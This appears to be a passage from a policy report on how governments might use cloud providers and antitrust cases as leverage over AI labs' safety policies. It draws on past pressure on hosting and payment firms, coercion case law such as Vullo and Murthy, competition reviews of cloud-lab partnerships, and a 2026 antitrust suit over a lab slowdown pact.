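The formula gives Amazon's gains on Anthropic and its losses from a tariff equal weight, but Amazon's managers may not. The gains are mostly on paper, while a tariff takes cash, and D'Innocenzio reported that Amazon's free cash flow for the past twelve months was minus $42.4 billion. The result would also be different for a smaller cloud company that owns no shares in a lab and has one big government customer.

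### Cloud companies as open regulators

Officials could instead use the cloud companies' position openly, by imposing published duties on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares this to banking, where the law already requires private firms to identify their customers, keep records and stop illicit payments. The paper also examines which of its four proposed roles cloud companies could perform with 2024 technology.

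As securers, cloud companies would protect models from theft. They already guard their buildings and networks well enough to stop opportunistic attackers, but probably not skilled, patient and well-funded ones. Labs would still have to secure their own accounts and staff.

As record keepers, cloud companies would store information about who used how much computing. This is the easiest role, because they already collect most of that information for billing.

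As verifiers, cloud companies would check what their customers told the government. A cloud company can probably tell a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model by looking at the number of chips, the power they draw and the traffic between them. It can also estimate the size of the run without access to the customer's code. If a customer rents 50,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy for 100 days, the run uses about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is above the 10<sup>26</sup> reporting threshold in Biden's order.

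It does need such access to find out which data went into a model or whether the lab ran a particular safety test. Confidential computing might solve this problem by using special hardware to prove one fact about a piece of work, such as that a test took place, without revealing anything else. At the time of the paper, developers had not fully validated these methods in everyday use.

As enforcers, cloud companies would limit or cut off customers that broke the rules. They can easily close an account, but to switch off one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running, they would need to see what the customer is running. Under an open scheme of this kind, they could therefore enforce a rule such as "no large training run without notifying the government", but they could not reliably check whether a lab had weakened a safeguard. To check most safety decisions, they would need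 the lab's cooperation or would have to test the finished model as any customer could.

A lab might try to avoid the reporting threshold by splitting a training run among several cloud companies. The paper argues that this would be difficult because each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were just above what current models need, a lab would have to use more than ten companies to keep each part below it. But the companies would have to share some information to notice a split run, which raises privacy and antitrust problems.

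Cloud companies' stakes in AI labs are a more serious problem. Google would be checking on its own lab, and Amazon would be checking on a company whose success is worth billions to it. The paper warns of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases and suggests outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps limits on the partnerships themselves. It also acknowledges that labs could move work to countries with looser rules, that better algorithms may reduce the need for huge data centres, and that governments could misuse their access. Its proposal is still a concept and needs more legal work.

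The US government also lacked the legal authority to require most of this from cloud companies. Emergency economic powers cover foreign customers, and the Defense Production Act lets the government request information but not set up a continuing system of checks. The government would have needed a new law to make cloud companies stop a US lab's training run.

### The customer-identification rule

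Commerce started with foreign customers, proposing a rule in January 2024 that would make US cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify those customers' identities (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The rule drew on two executive orders (Akin, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Trump issued the first in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rented American servers. Biden's 2023 order added a duty to report foreign customers that trained powerful AI models.

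The proposal left a lot to official discretion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that the proposal's definition of a reportable model might cover every sufficiently large model, and that the commerce secretary would set the technical limits later. The Bureau of Industry and Security could also have imposed "special measures" to restrict malicious foreign users' access to American clouds. A federal advisory committee on telecommunications had already criticised the idea of checking all foreign customers as ineffective against hackers and harmful to both privacy and American cloud companies.

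The rule seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which provided the main basis for the AI reporting duty. There is no public sign that Commerce has since finished the rule or formally withdrawn it.

The export rule of November 2026 brings back part of the same idea by giving exporters and data-centre operators good reason to find out where a large customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. But neither rule would require Amazon to report on Anthropic or Microsoft to report on OpenAI, because those labs are American.

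### Published rules, private requests and the new Congress

When a government publishes a rule, a cloud company can read the criteria, work out whether it complies and object in public. The November rule sets a threshold of 12 million and is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so critics can argue for a different number. If an official instead pressures a cloud company in a private phone call, the lab that uses it may not know about the call. A lab that finds out can go to court, because free-speech law limits what officials may do through third parties, but it first has to prove what the official said.

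A published rule still leaves room for private pressure, because someone has to decide each licence application and an official could hint that an unrelated favour would help. Export law also exempts BIS from much of the ordinary court review of agency decisions. A rule offers better protection if it sets deadlines, requires written reasons and allows appeals. *Governing Through the Cloud* likewise calls for formal rules on when a developer may lose access to computing, official channels between regulators and cloud companies, and an appeals process.

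Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Even before the November rule appeared, Morrison Foerster noted predictions of intense congressional oversight of chip exports. Committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and subpoena messages between officials and cloud companies. That could make it riskier for officials to pressure companies privately, since their requests might become public within months. The new majorities can also attach conditions to agency budgets and bargain over any renewal of the Defense Production Act.

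They will find it harder to change the law. A bill on customer identification or licence procedures would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. The administration will also still decide individual contracts and licences. Congress may also add pressure. A committee chair who wants stricter safeguards on AI models can summon the head of a cloud company as easily as the head of a lab, and the cloud company will have its own reasons to stay on good terms with the committee.

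## How have governments pressed hosting companies before, and what limits has the law set?

In 2010 a Senate committee chairman questioned Amazon about one of its cloud customers, WikiLeaks, a site that publishes secret documents. WikiLeaks had begun releasing leaked US diplomatic cables in late November. Internet attacks on its Swedish host started that Sunday, and the site moved to Amazon's self-service servers, the Associated Press (2010) reported. On Tuesday the staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the homeland security committee, contacted Amazon for an explanation. By Wednesday morning Amazon had stopped hosting the site.

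Lieberman mentioned no threat in his account, published in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Amazon Severs Ties with Wikileaks*. He praised Amazon's decision to stop hosting WikiLeaks, called on every other company hosting it to do the same, and said he would ask Amazon how it planned to keep stolen classified information off its servers.

Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted the decision. In its statement, reprinted in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), it said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service, which required customers to own or control the rights to their content and to publish nothing that would injure anyone. The blogger John Gruber (2010) thought Amazon's argument was strong. WikiLeaks called Amazon cowardly and accused it of lying, according to *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010).

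The point about rights is weaker than the one about injury, since US law gives no copyright in documents that federal employees write as part of their jobs. The one-day gap suggests that the call from Lieberman's staff mattered, but the call may only have alerted Amazon's managers to a customer they had never reviewed, because Amazon didn't screen people who signed up online. Either way, Amazon's terms were broad enough to give it a reason unrelated to the senator.

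### The sheriff and the card companies

Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, made a much more explicit demand in 2015. He wanted to shut down the adult section of Backpage, a classified-ads website, because he believed it promoted prostitution and sex trafficking. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. So on 29 June he wrote to the heads of Visa and MasterCard, telling them to "cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to buy ads on Backpage. He cited the federal money-laundering law and asked each company to name a contact within a week. Both companies quickly cut off all of Backpage, although adult ads were only one of its eleven categories.

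Backpage sued Sheriff Dart, and the lawsuit exposed documents that outsiders seldom see. Judge Richard Posner (2015) described them for a federal appeals court in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Thomas J. Dart*. Before Dart sent the letter, one of his staff wrote a memo suggesting "reminders" to the card companies that they could face prosecution and heavy fines. The day after the letter, Dart's communications director told Visa that the tone of the next morning's press conference would depend on whether the company cut ties with Backpage that night. One Visa employee wrote to another that such messages "could easily be taken for blackmail".

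Visa nevertheless swore in an affidavit that it had never felt threatened. The trial judge thought the card companies might have left Backpage for their own business reasons, and refused to order Dart to stop. The appeals court reversed that decision. Posner pointed out that the companies had known for years what Backpage advertised, and had left only after a law-enforcement officer threatened them.

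### A prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Under the order, any person or company that gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison. That May, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, according to court staff, and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

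Microsoft disputes this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company's measures had not included ending its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. A spokesperson was vaguer, saying Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services". Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* cites a report that Microsoft said the court itself had moved Khan's email.

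These statements can all be true, because the court remained a customer even though Khan lost his account. It is unclear who removed him and whether Microsoft told the court that he had to be removed. US officials did not need to make a private request, because the published order already exposed Microsoft to severe penalties. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an overview on the news site Justice Info, puts the maximum at 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

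Microsoft later looked for a way to stay out of such cases. According to Heise online, Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company only provides a technical platform, so customers must decide which of their employees may use it. Under that interpretation, Microsoft could obey the sanctions without closing accounts. The court began replacing Microsoft's office software anyway.

### Parler, without a known request

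Amazon also stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, in January 2021, days after rioters stormed the US Capitol. Amazon had told Parler several times that its users' posts broke Amazon's acceptable use policy, according to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog. Parler didn't deny this, but said it was working on the problem.

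No evidence has emerged that an official asked Amazon to suspend Parler's service. Parler sued only Amazon, alleging an antitrust conspiracy, breach of contract and interference with its business (*Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021). The judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. By then Parler had only a minimal web page on a Russian-owned hosting service, according to Rosenblatt's *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (2021).

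Amazon cut off both WikiLeaks and Parler within days of a political uproar and gave much the same reason each time, but only the WikiLeaks decision followed a known contact with officials. Public anger, worried employees or fear of future regulation can be enough to make a cloud company drop a customer, so a sudden cutoff is poor evidence of a government request.

In all four cases the company withdrew a service. No supplier made a customer rewrite its own rules, as an official would need to get a lab's usage ban lifted. The targets also found workarounds, at least for a while. WikiLeaks went back to its Swedish host, and Backpage kept running by making its adult ads free. A website or an email account needs few machines, so it is far easier to move than the systems a frontier lab uses to train models and serve customers.

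### Why intermediaries give way

The law professor Seth Kreimer argued in *Censorship by Proxy* (2006) that governments that cannot easily reach a speaker look for a weak link between the speaker and the audience, such as an internet provider, a search engine or a payment company. Such companies tend to give way because any one customer brings in little money, while a penalty or even a lawyer's bill can cost much more. A cautious company will drop a risky customer even if it thinks punishment is unlikely. Officials may also be able to hurt the company's other lines of business.

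Kreimer's best evidence comes from Pennsylvania, which asked internet providers to block about 400 web addresses suspected of carrying child pornography. In all but one instance, the providers complied without a court order. After one provider insisted on an order, the state's attorney general issued a press release that effectively accused the provider of helping paedophiles. Blocking a whole site or server was easier than blocking a single page, and a court found that the providers had also cut off access to about 1.2 million innocent sites. Kreimer was one of the lawyers who challenged the programme, but these findings are the court's.

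Backpage fits his theory well. It had revenue of $135 million in 2014, while Visa and MasterCard together had more than $22 billion. If the two card companies had kept 2% of Backpage's revenue (a generous guess), they would have earned $2.7 million, or about 0.01% of their own revenue. Posner thought they might have resisted the sheriff if Backpage had supplied a very large part of their income.

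A frontier lab is a far more valuable customer. Anthropic's contract is worth about 1.5% of Amazon's yearly revenue, more than a hundred times that share. Kreimer's argument about money is therefore weaker for Amazon and Anthropic than for an internet provider and a small website. His point about other lines of business is stronger, because the most costly threats to a hyperscaler are threats to the rest of its business.

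Supporters of regulating through intermediaries reply that customers will leave a provider that gives in too easily. Kreimer doubted this, partly because customers often can't tell that a provider has blocked anything. A lab would notice if its chips stopped arriving, but it might never learn why.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from the government, not from private companies, so Amazon could drop WikiLeaks or Parler without violating it. Dropping them would raise a constitutional issue if an official made Amazon do it.

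The Supreme Court ruled on government pressure against a book distributor in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* in 1963. A Rhode Island commission had sent the distributor notices listing publications the commission considered objectionable, and police officers followed up with visits. The commission had no power to punish anyone itself, but the distributor stopped selling the books because it feared going to court. The justices decided that the distributor had not acted voluntarily and that this "system of informal censorship" was unconstitutional.

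The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance through companies that New York State regulated. By the NRA's account, the state's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, met executives of the insurer Lloyd's in February 2018 and offered to overlook violations in its other business if it stopped insuring gun groups. Weeks later she sent letters encouraging all the banks and insurers she regulated to review their ties to the NRA.

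The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's claim go ahead. In such a claim, the plaintiff must describe conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency can also count. The NRA's claim could proceed even though some of the insurance was illegal and Vullo had acted against business relationships rather than speech itself.

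Lower courts have used a more detailed checklist. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* lists four factors from the appeals court in the NRA's case: the official's wording and tone, the official's regulatory power, whether the company perceived a threat, and, perhaps most important, whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

The Supreme Court's ruling only allowed the NRA to continue its lawsuit. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) explains that the justices assumed the NRA's allegations were true, and that the NRA still had to support them with evidence. The appeals court had also found that Vullo could not be made to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted, and the justices did not take up that question.

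Officials also remain free to persuade. Posner wrote that Dart could denounce Backpage as much as he liked, even in his official capacity, as long as he made no threats. An official may likewise tell a cloud company that a lab's policy is foolish or dangerous and urge it to reconsider working with the lab. If the company then acts to please the government, the official has probably done nothing unlawful.

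### Proving the cause

Four weeks after the NRA's victory, the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and five social media users had accused federal officials of pressing platforms such as Facebook to remove posts, including posts about COVID-19. Lower courts had found that officials probably coerced the platforms, and had restricted officials' contacts with them. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law.

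The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* lost because they lacked standing, the right to bring a case. To have standing in a federal court, a plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury that is traceable to the defendant and that the court can remedy (Mayer Brown, 2024). Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the platforms' restrictions, according to Howe's *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had often done so before officials contacted them, according to Midpage's *Murthy v. Missouri*.

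The plaintiffs also wanted a court order covering the future, so they had to show a substantial risk that officials would cause new restrictions, and past harm alone wasn't enough. Because the platforms made the final decisions, an order against the officials might not have prevented any restrictions.

Backpage had much better evidence on all these points. It had a letter that named the site, a response within days, and internal messages from the companies that gave in. The sheriff's office was also still trying to cut off Backpage's income.

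### Alder goes to court

Suppose the invented dispute between the lab Alder and its cloud company, Brandt, takes place in the United States. A federal official has told Brandt by phone that Alder's ban on face tracking is a problem for Brandt's contract bid. Alder has ninety days to lift the ban or lose its chip lease, and it wants to sue the official.

Alder would first have to show that the official was attacking its speech. This may be its hardest task, because a usage ban is a contract term restricting what customers do. Alder could argue that the ban expresses its views on surveillance, or that lifting it would force its model to produce material Alder objects to. The courts haven't settled how far either argument extends, and Anthropic's own lawsuits against the government in 2026 raise related questions. The case would be much closer to *Vullo* if Alder had publicly criticised government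 surveillance and the official wanted to punish it for that. An official who only wants a useful tool for the police is not obviously suppressing anyone's views. Free-speech law may therefore protect a lab's public statements better than its usage policy.

Alder would also have to show that the official threatened Brandt. The four factors give it a reasonable case, provided that it can prove what the official said:

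| Factor | The sheriff's letter about Backpage | The official's call to Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | "Cease and desist", on official stationery | A polite remark |
| Power over the company | Only indirect, through other agencies | A say in a contract Brandt wants |
| How the company took it | Visa employees mentioned blackmail | Only Brandt knows |
| Mention of consequences | Prosecution for money laundering | "A problem for the bid" |

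Alder can testify about why it would lift the ban, but it also has to prove why Brandt made the demand. Brandt could say that its other customers disliked the ban, or that it wanted the chips for itself. Alder's case would be stronger if Brandt had offered to renew the lease a week before the call and withdrawn the offer a day after it.

Even if Alder won in court, it might still lose the lease. A court could order the official to stop threatening Brandt, as the appeals court did with the sheriff. The sheriff also had to send the card companies a copy of the order, but it didn't require Visa or MasterCard to serve Backpage again. Alder could try suing Brandt too, but letting a lease expire doesn't breach it. If the official misused the bidding process, normally only the bidders could challenge that, and Alder isn't one.

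### Requests made in private

Private pressure is hard to challenge mainly because the people who know about it have reasons to keep quiet. The official won't disclose it, and Brandt still wants the contract and may not want to admit that it gave in. Posner warned that a company in this position will say it acted on principle, and that courts would give officials a "foolproof" method of coercion if they accepted such explanations too readily.

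Alder could demand emails and phone records once its lawsuit was under way. But a judge will usually dismiss a complaint early unless it already contains specific facts that make the claim plausible, so Alder would need some evidence before it could force anyone to hand over more. The NRA said that the chairman of Lockton, which administered its insurance, had called in distress to say Lockton would cut ties for fear of "losing [its] license" in New York. A lab may similarly depend on someone at its cloud company to tell it what happened.

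A published order is easier for a lab to challenge than informal pressure, because nobody has to prove that it exists and lawyers can dispute its legal basis, as they have with the export controls of June 2026. Eric Iverson, an American lawyer at the International Criminal Court, challenged Trump's sanctions order and won temporary protection from prosecution within about three months of its being issued. *Orwell's Armchair* (Bambauer, 2012) argued that open censorship laws are preferable to indirect methods of controlling the internet, and that existing law left officials free to use most of the indirect ones. *Vullo* has since made threats and improper offers riskier for officials, but it did little to make them easier to prove.

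Lawsuits are also slow, and Alder has ninety days. Backpage waited five months for the appeals court's final order, even though it had the sheriff's letter as evidence. The NRA waited more than six years after Vullo's meeting with Lloyd's for a ruling that its case could continue.

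## Do antitrust cases give governments a hold over labs' safety policies?

Officials can worry a cloud company without making a threat that a court could later examine, because antitrust authorities can lawfully open an inquiry, demand internal documents and take more than a year to decide. Since 2023, authorities in Britain, Germany, the European Union and the United States have looked into most of the large partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs. There is no public evidence that any of these authorities asked for a change in a lab's safety policy, but an open case could make a company more eager to please the government. Antitrust law also makes it risky for labs to agree to slow down together.

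### When a minority stake counts as a merger

Authorities review mergers because a company that takes over a rival or an important supplier may then raise prices or shut out competitors. Buying a minority stake or signing a large cloud contract can have a similar effect if it gives one company enough influence over the other. Countries differ on how much influence is enough.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's commercial policy, including its strategic direction. This is a low threshold, one level below de facto control, which is the ability to determine that policy. Material influence can come from votes and board seats, but also from a supply contract or a loan. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a lender might have material influence if it could threaten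 to withdraw a loan unless the borrower pursued a particular policy. The CMA may also consider whether a company avoids certain strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with an investor.

Both examples describe leverage in the sense used here, so the CMA's reviews are useful evidence on whether a cloud company has a hold on a lab. The reviews are less useful on safety, because "policy" in these decisions means a company's behaviour in the marketplace. That probably includes the date of a model's release, but it might not include a ban on some military use.

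When the CMA reviewed Anthropic's partnerships, it could act only if the target's UK turnover was above £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product in the UK. It also had to act within four months of learning the main facts. The European Commission can review only deals that bring lasting control, while Germany's authority can act on "competitively significant influence". US law covers the purchase of any part of a company's shares if it may substantially lessen competition, but exempts purely passive investments. Other US antitrust rules apply to contracts, so an exclusive cloud deal can be illegal even without a share purchase.

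### Nine reviews and no prohibition

| Partnership | Authority | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft – OpenAI | Germany | November 2023, no review | OpenAI had done too little business in Germany |
| Microsoft – Mistral | UK | May 2024, no jurisdiction | No material influence |
| Microsoft – OpenAI | European Commission | June 2024, no merger review | No lasting control |
| Microsoft – Inflection | UK | 4 September 2024, cleared | Inflection had little presence in the UK |
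| Microsoft – Inflection | European Commission | September 2024, dropped | Member states withdrew their requests for a review |
| Amazon – Anthropic | UK | 27 September 2024, no jurisdiction | Turnover and market share too small |
| Google – Anthropic | UK | 19 November 2024, no jurisdiction | No material influence |
| Microsoft – Inflection | Germany | November 2024, no review | Inflection had done too little business in Germany |
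| Microsoft – OpenAI | UK | 5 March 2025, no jurisdiction | Strong influence, but no new control |

The German authority considered Microsoft's influence over OpenAI strong enough to meet the influence test in merger law, and said it would review the relationship again if that influence grew. The European Commission sent follow-up questions about the two companies' exclusivity clauses under its rules on restrictive agreements, which are separate from its merger rules.

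The CMA's review of Microsoft and OpenAI was the most detailed. It began on 8 December 2023, less than three weeks after OpenAI's board fired and rehired Sam Altman. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which was too long ago for the CMA to review. The CMA could therefore consider only whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

OpenAI changed its account during the review. At first it said Microsoft had neither kind of power, and stressed that OpenAI alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. In September 2024 it told the CMA about Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) blacks out the inputs and most of the examples. OpenAI had a reason to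 complain about Microsoft at the time, because it was preparing a restructuring that needed Microsoft's consent.

The CMA considered internal documents from Microsoft and OpenAI as well as what OpenAI told it. It concluded that Microsoft could use computing to exert "a high degree of influence" over OpenAI, but it also found that OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests by finding new investors, buying computing elsewhere and working with other companies. The CMA thought Microsoft had influenced the events that led to Altman's return but had not driven them. It thought Altman might not have come back without Microsoft's support, and that OpenAI's staff and executives had also played an important part.

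The CMA thought Google had much less influence over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares and no board seat, and other investors had the same or similar rights to be consulted. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon and sold its models through several channels. Google and Anthropic were often in contact, but mostly about technical matters, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy. Google's consultation rights dated from October 2022, but the CMA first learned of them about 18 months later, in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon.

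In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA closed the case because Anthropic's UK sales were too small, without deciding whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Anthropic had to tell Amazon first about any potential change of control so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. The full decision redacts this right.

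Anthropic would now have trouble arguing that it is too small for a UK merger review. The UK turnover threshold rose to £100 million in 2025, but that is only about 0.2% of Anthropic's current annualized sales. The CMA would still need a new deal or an increase in a partner's influence before it could start a review.

A company can face a merger review without buying any shares, as Microsoft did after it hired most of the start-up Inflection's team in March 2024 and gained access to its intellectual property. Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* explains that the CMA gave considerable weight to the transfer of the core team when it decided that the arrangement counted as acquiring a business. Microsoft could have faced the same kind of review if it had hired most of OpenAI's staff in November 2023.

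In the United States, the FTC's study of the partnerships gathered information but charged nobody. Press reports in late 2024 said the FTC had also opened a broad investigation of Microsoft, covering its cloud business, software licensing and AI. Reports in March 2025 said the investigation was continuing under the new chairman, Andrew Ferguson. None of these reports mentioned a lab's safety policy.

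### The plan to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic

The US Justice Department came closest to breaking up one of these partnerships, in a case about internet search. The department and a group of states sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside the results.

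On 20 November 2024, the government proposed remedies that would have required Google to sell its Chrome browser, stop paying other companies to make its search engine the default, and share data with competitors. They would also have barred Google from owning any interest in a search competitor or a rival "query-based AI product", which would have forced it to sell its stake in Anthropic. People can ask a chatbot many of the questions they would otherwise type into a search engine, and the government feared that Google would use AI to protect its monopoly.

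Anthropic objected in a February 2025 filing, which the law firm Mintz (2025) quotes. It argued that a forced sale would depress its market value and seriously affect its "ability to develop new products". It also argued that weakening Anthropic would strengthen its much larger rivals, "creating the very injury to competition" that the government wanted to cure.

On 7 March 2025, the government dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments. The U.S. Department of Justice explained in its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) that evidence gathered since November showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". It still worried that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of future investments instead. Godoy (2025) reported in *US drops bid to make Google sell AI investments in antitrust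 case* that the Justice Department and 38 state attorneys general still wanted Google to sell Chrome.

In his remedies decision of 2 September 2025, Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome, but barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data. Google kept its stake in Anthropic. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

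The Justice Department gave no reason related to AI safety for making the demand or for dropping it, but the episode shows how much discretion officials have. Although a judge decides the remedy, the government chooses what to ask for, and for three and a half months the identity of Anthropic's future shareholders depended on that choice.

The same demand, that Google sell its stake in Anthropic, would be a much bigger threat now. If Google's 13.7% stake is worth as much per share as Amazon's, it is worth about $222 billion. Selling quickly at a 10% discount would cost Google about $22 billion, which is more than the estimated profit Amazon would lose over five years if it gave up a third of the federal cloud market. The sale could also lower Anthropic's share price. If the buyers were unaffiliated, it could also turn Google's shares into voting shares, although the founders would keep their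 majority.

### Could an open case make a partner compliant?

Competition authorities would find it hard to demand a safety change openly. They have to show harm to competition and choose a remedy that addresses it. An order to lift a ban on military use of a model would not help competition in search or cloud computing. The published decisions contain many redactions, but the readable parts concern investment, computing, intellectual property and sales.

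Officials can stretch what counts as a competition problem. In 2025 the FTC let the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic merge on condition that the combined company would not coordinate with others to withhold advertising from publishers because of their political views. The FTC presented this as a remedy for collusion among advertisers. A similar condition on an AI deal might stop a cloud company and a lab from agreeing on which customers to refuse. A condition requiring the lab to change a rule it had made alone would be harder to justify.

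A company might also make concessions without being asked. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI and much of its exclusivity while the CMA was reviewing the partnership. When the CMA closed the case, it cited recent changes that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for computing. This is some evidence that an open case can change a partner's behaviour, but OpenAI's rapidly growing need for computing explains the loss of exclusivity at least as well. The CMA had also been open about these concerns, whereas Microsoft would have had to know or guess what officials wanted on safety in order to please them.

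The length of a case affects how much pressure it creates. The CMA finished its review of Google and Anthropic less than four months after first inviting comments, according to its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*. It spent almost 15 months on Microsoft and OpenAI. The timeline in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* shows that the formal inquiry opened only the day before the decision, so no statutory deadline was running until then. Microsoft had reason to stay on good terms with the CMA even after the partnership was cleared, because it still faced a separate British investigation of its cloud business (Bloomberg Law, *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog*, 2025).

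In the United States, political control of the antitrust agencies has increased. President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. In mid-2026 Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, took direct charge of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division without a formal announcement, which worried observers, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. An administration that wanted to link an antitrust case to an unrelated favour would now meet less resistance inside these agencies, but that isn't evidence that anyone has made such a link over AI safety.

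### When labs want to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that the US government should mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI responded favourably the same day.

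A lab may delay a model on its own for as long as it likes, but agreeing with competitors to do so carries legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits and harms to competition.

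Safety is a weaker defence under this rule than it may sound. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete for work on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that agree to release models more slowly because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. Sharing test methods or information about attacks would be legally safer, since this can improve the labs' products without limiting competition.

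Altman said two days after the essay that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a paid subscription, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

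Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the subscribers rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer that the other companies accepted, and cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake or object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

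The obvious weakness in their case is that saying a slowdown would be good is different from promising to slow down. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work is probably more useful to them than the essay, though that work may not have involved any limits on development.

Even so, the suit could be costly, because US law triples antitrust damages. Suppose a slowdown reduced the value of 20 million subscriptions by $1 a month each for a year (invented figures). The damages would be $240 million, tripled to $720 million, or about 1% of Anthropic's current yearly sales. The companies could afford that. The subscribers also want a court order, which could stop the cooperation.

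The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption, though senators tried to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Trump rejected the labs' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". FTC chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics of the big AI companies agreed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse, though they also proposed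 a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

Many antitrust specialists think the labs can manage without an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected answers from unnamed experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but saw value in agency guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law.

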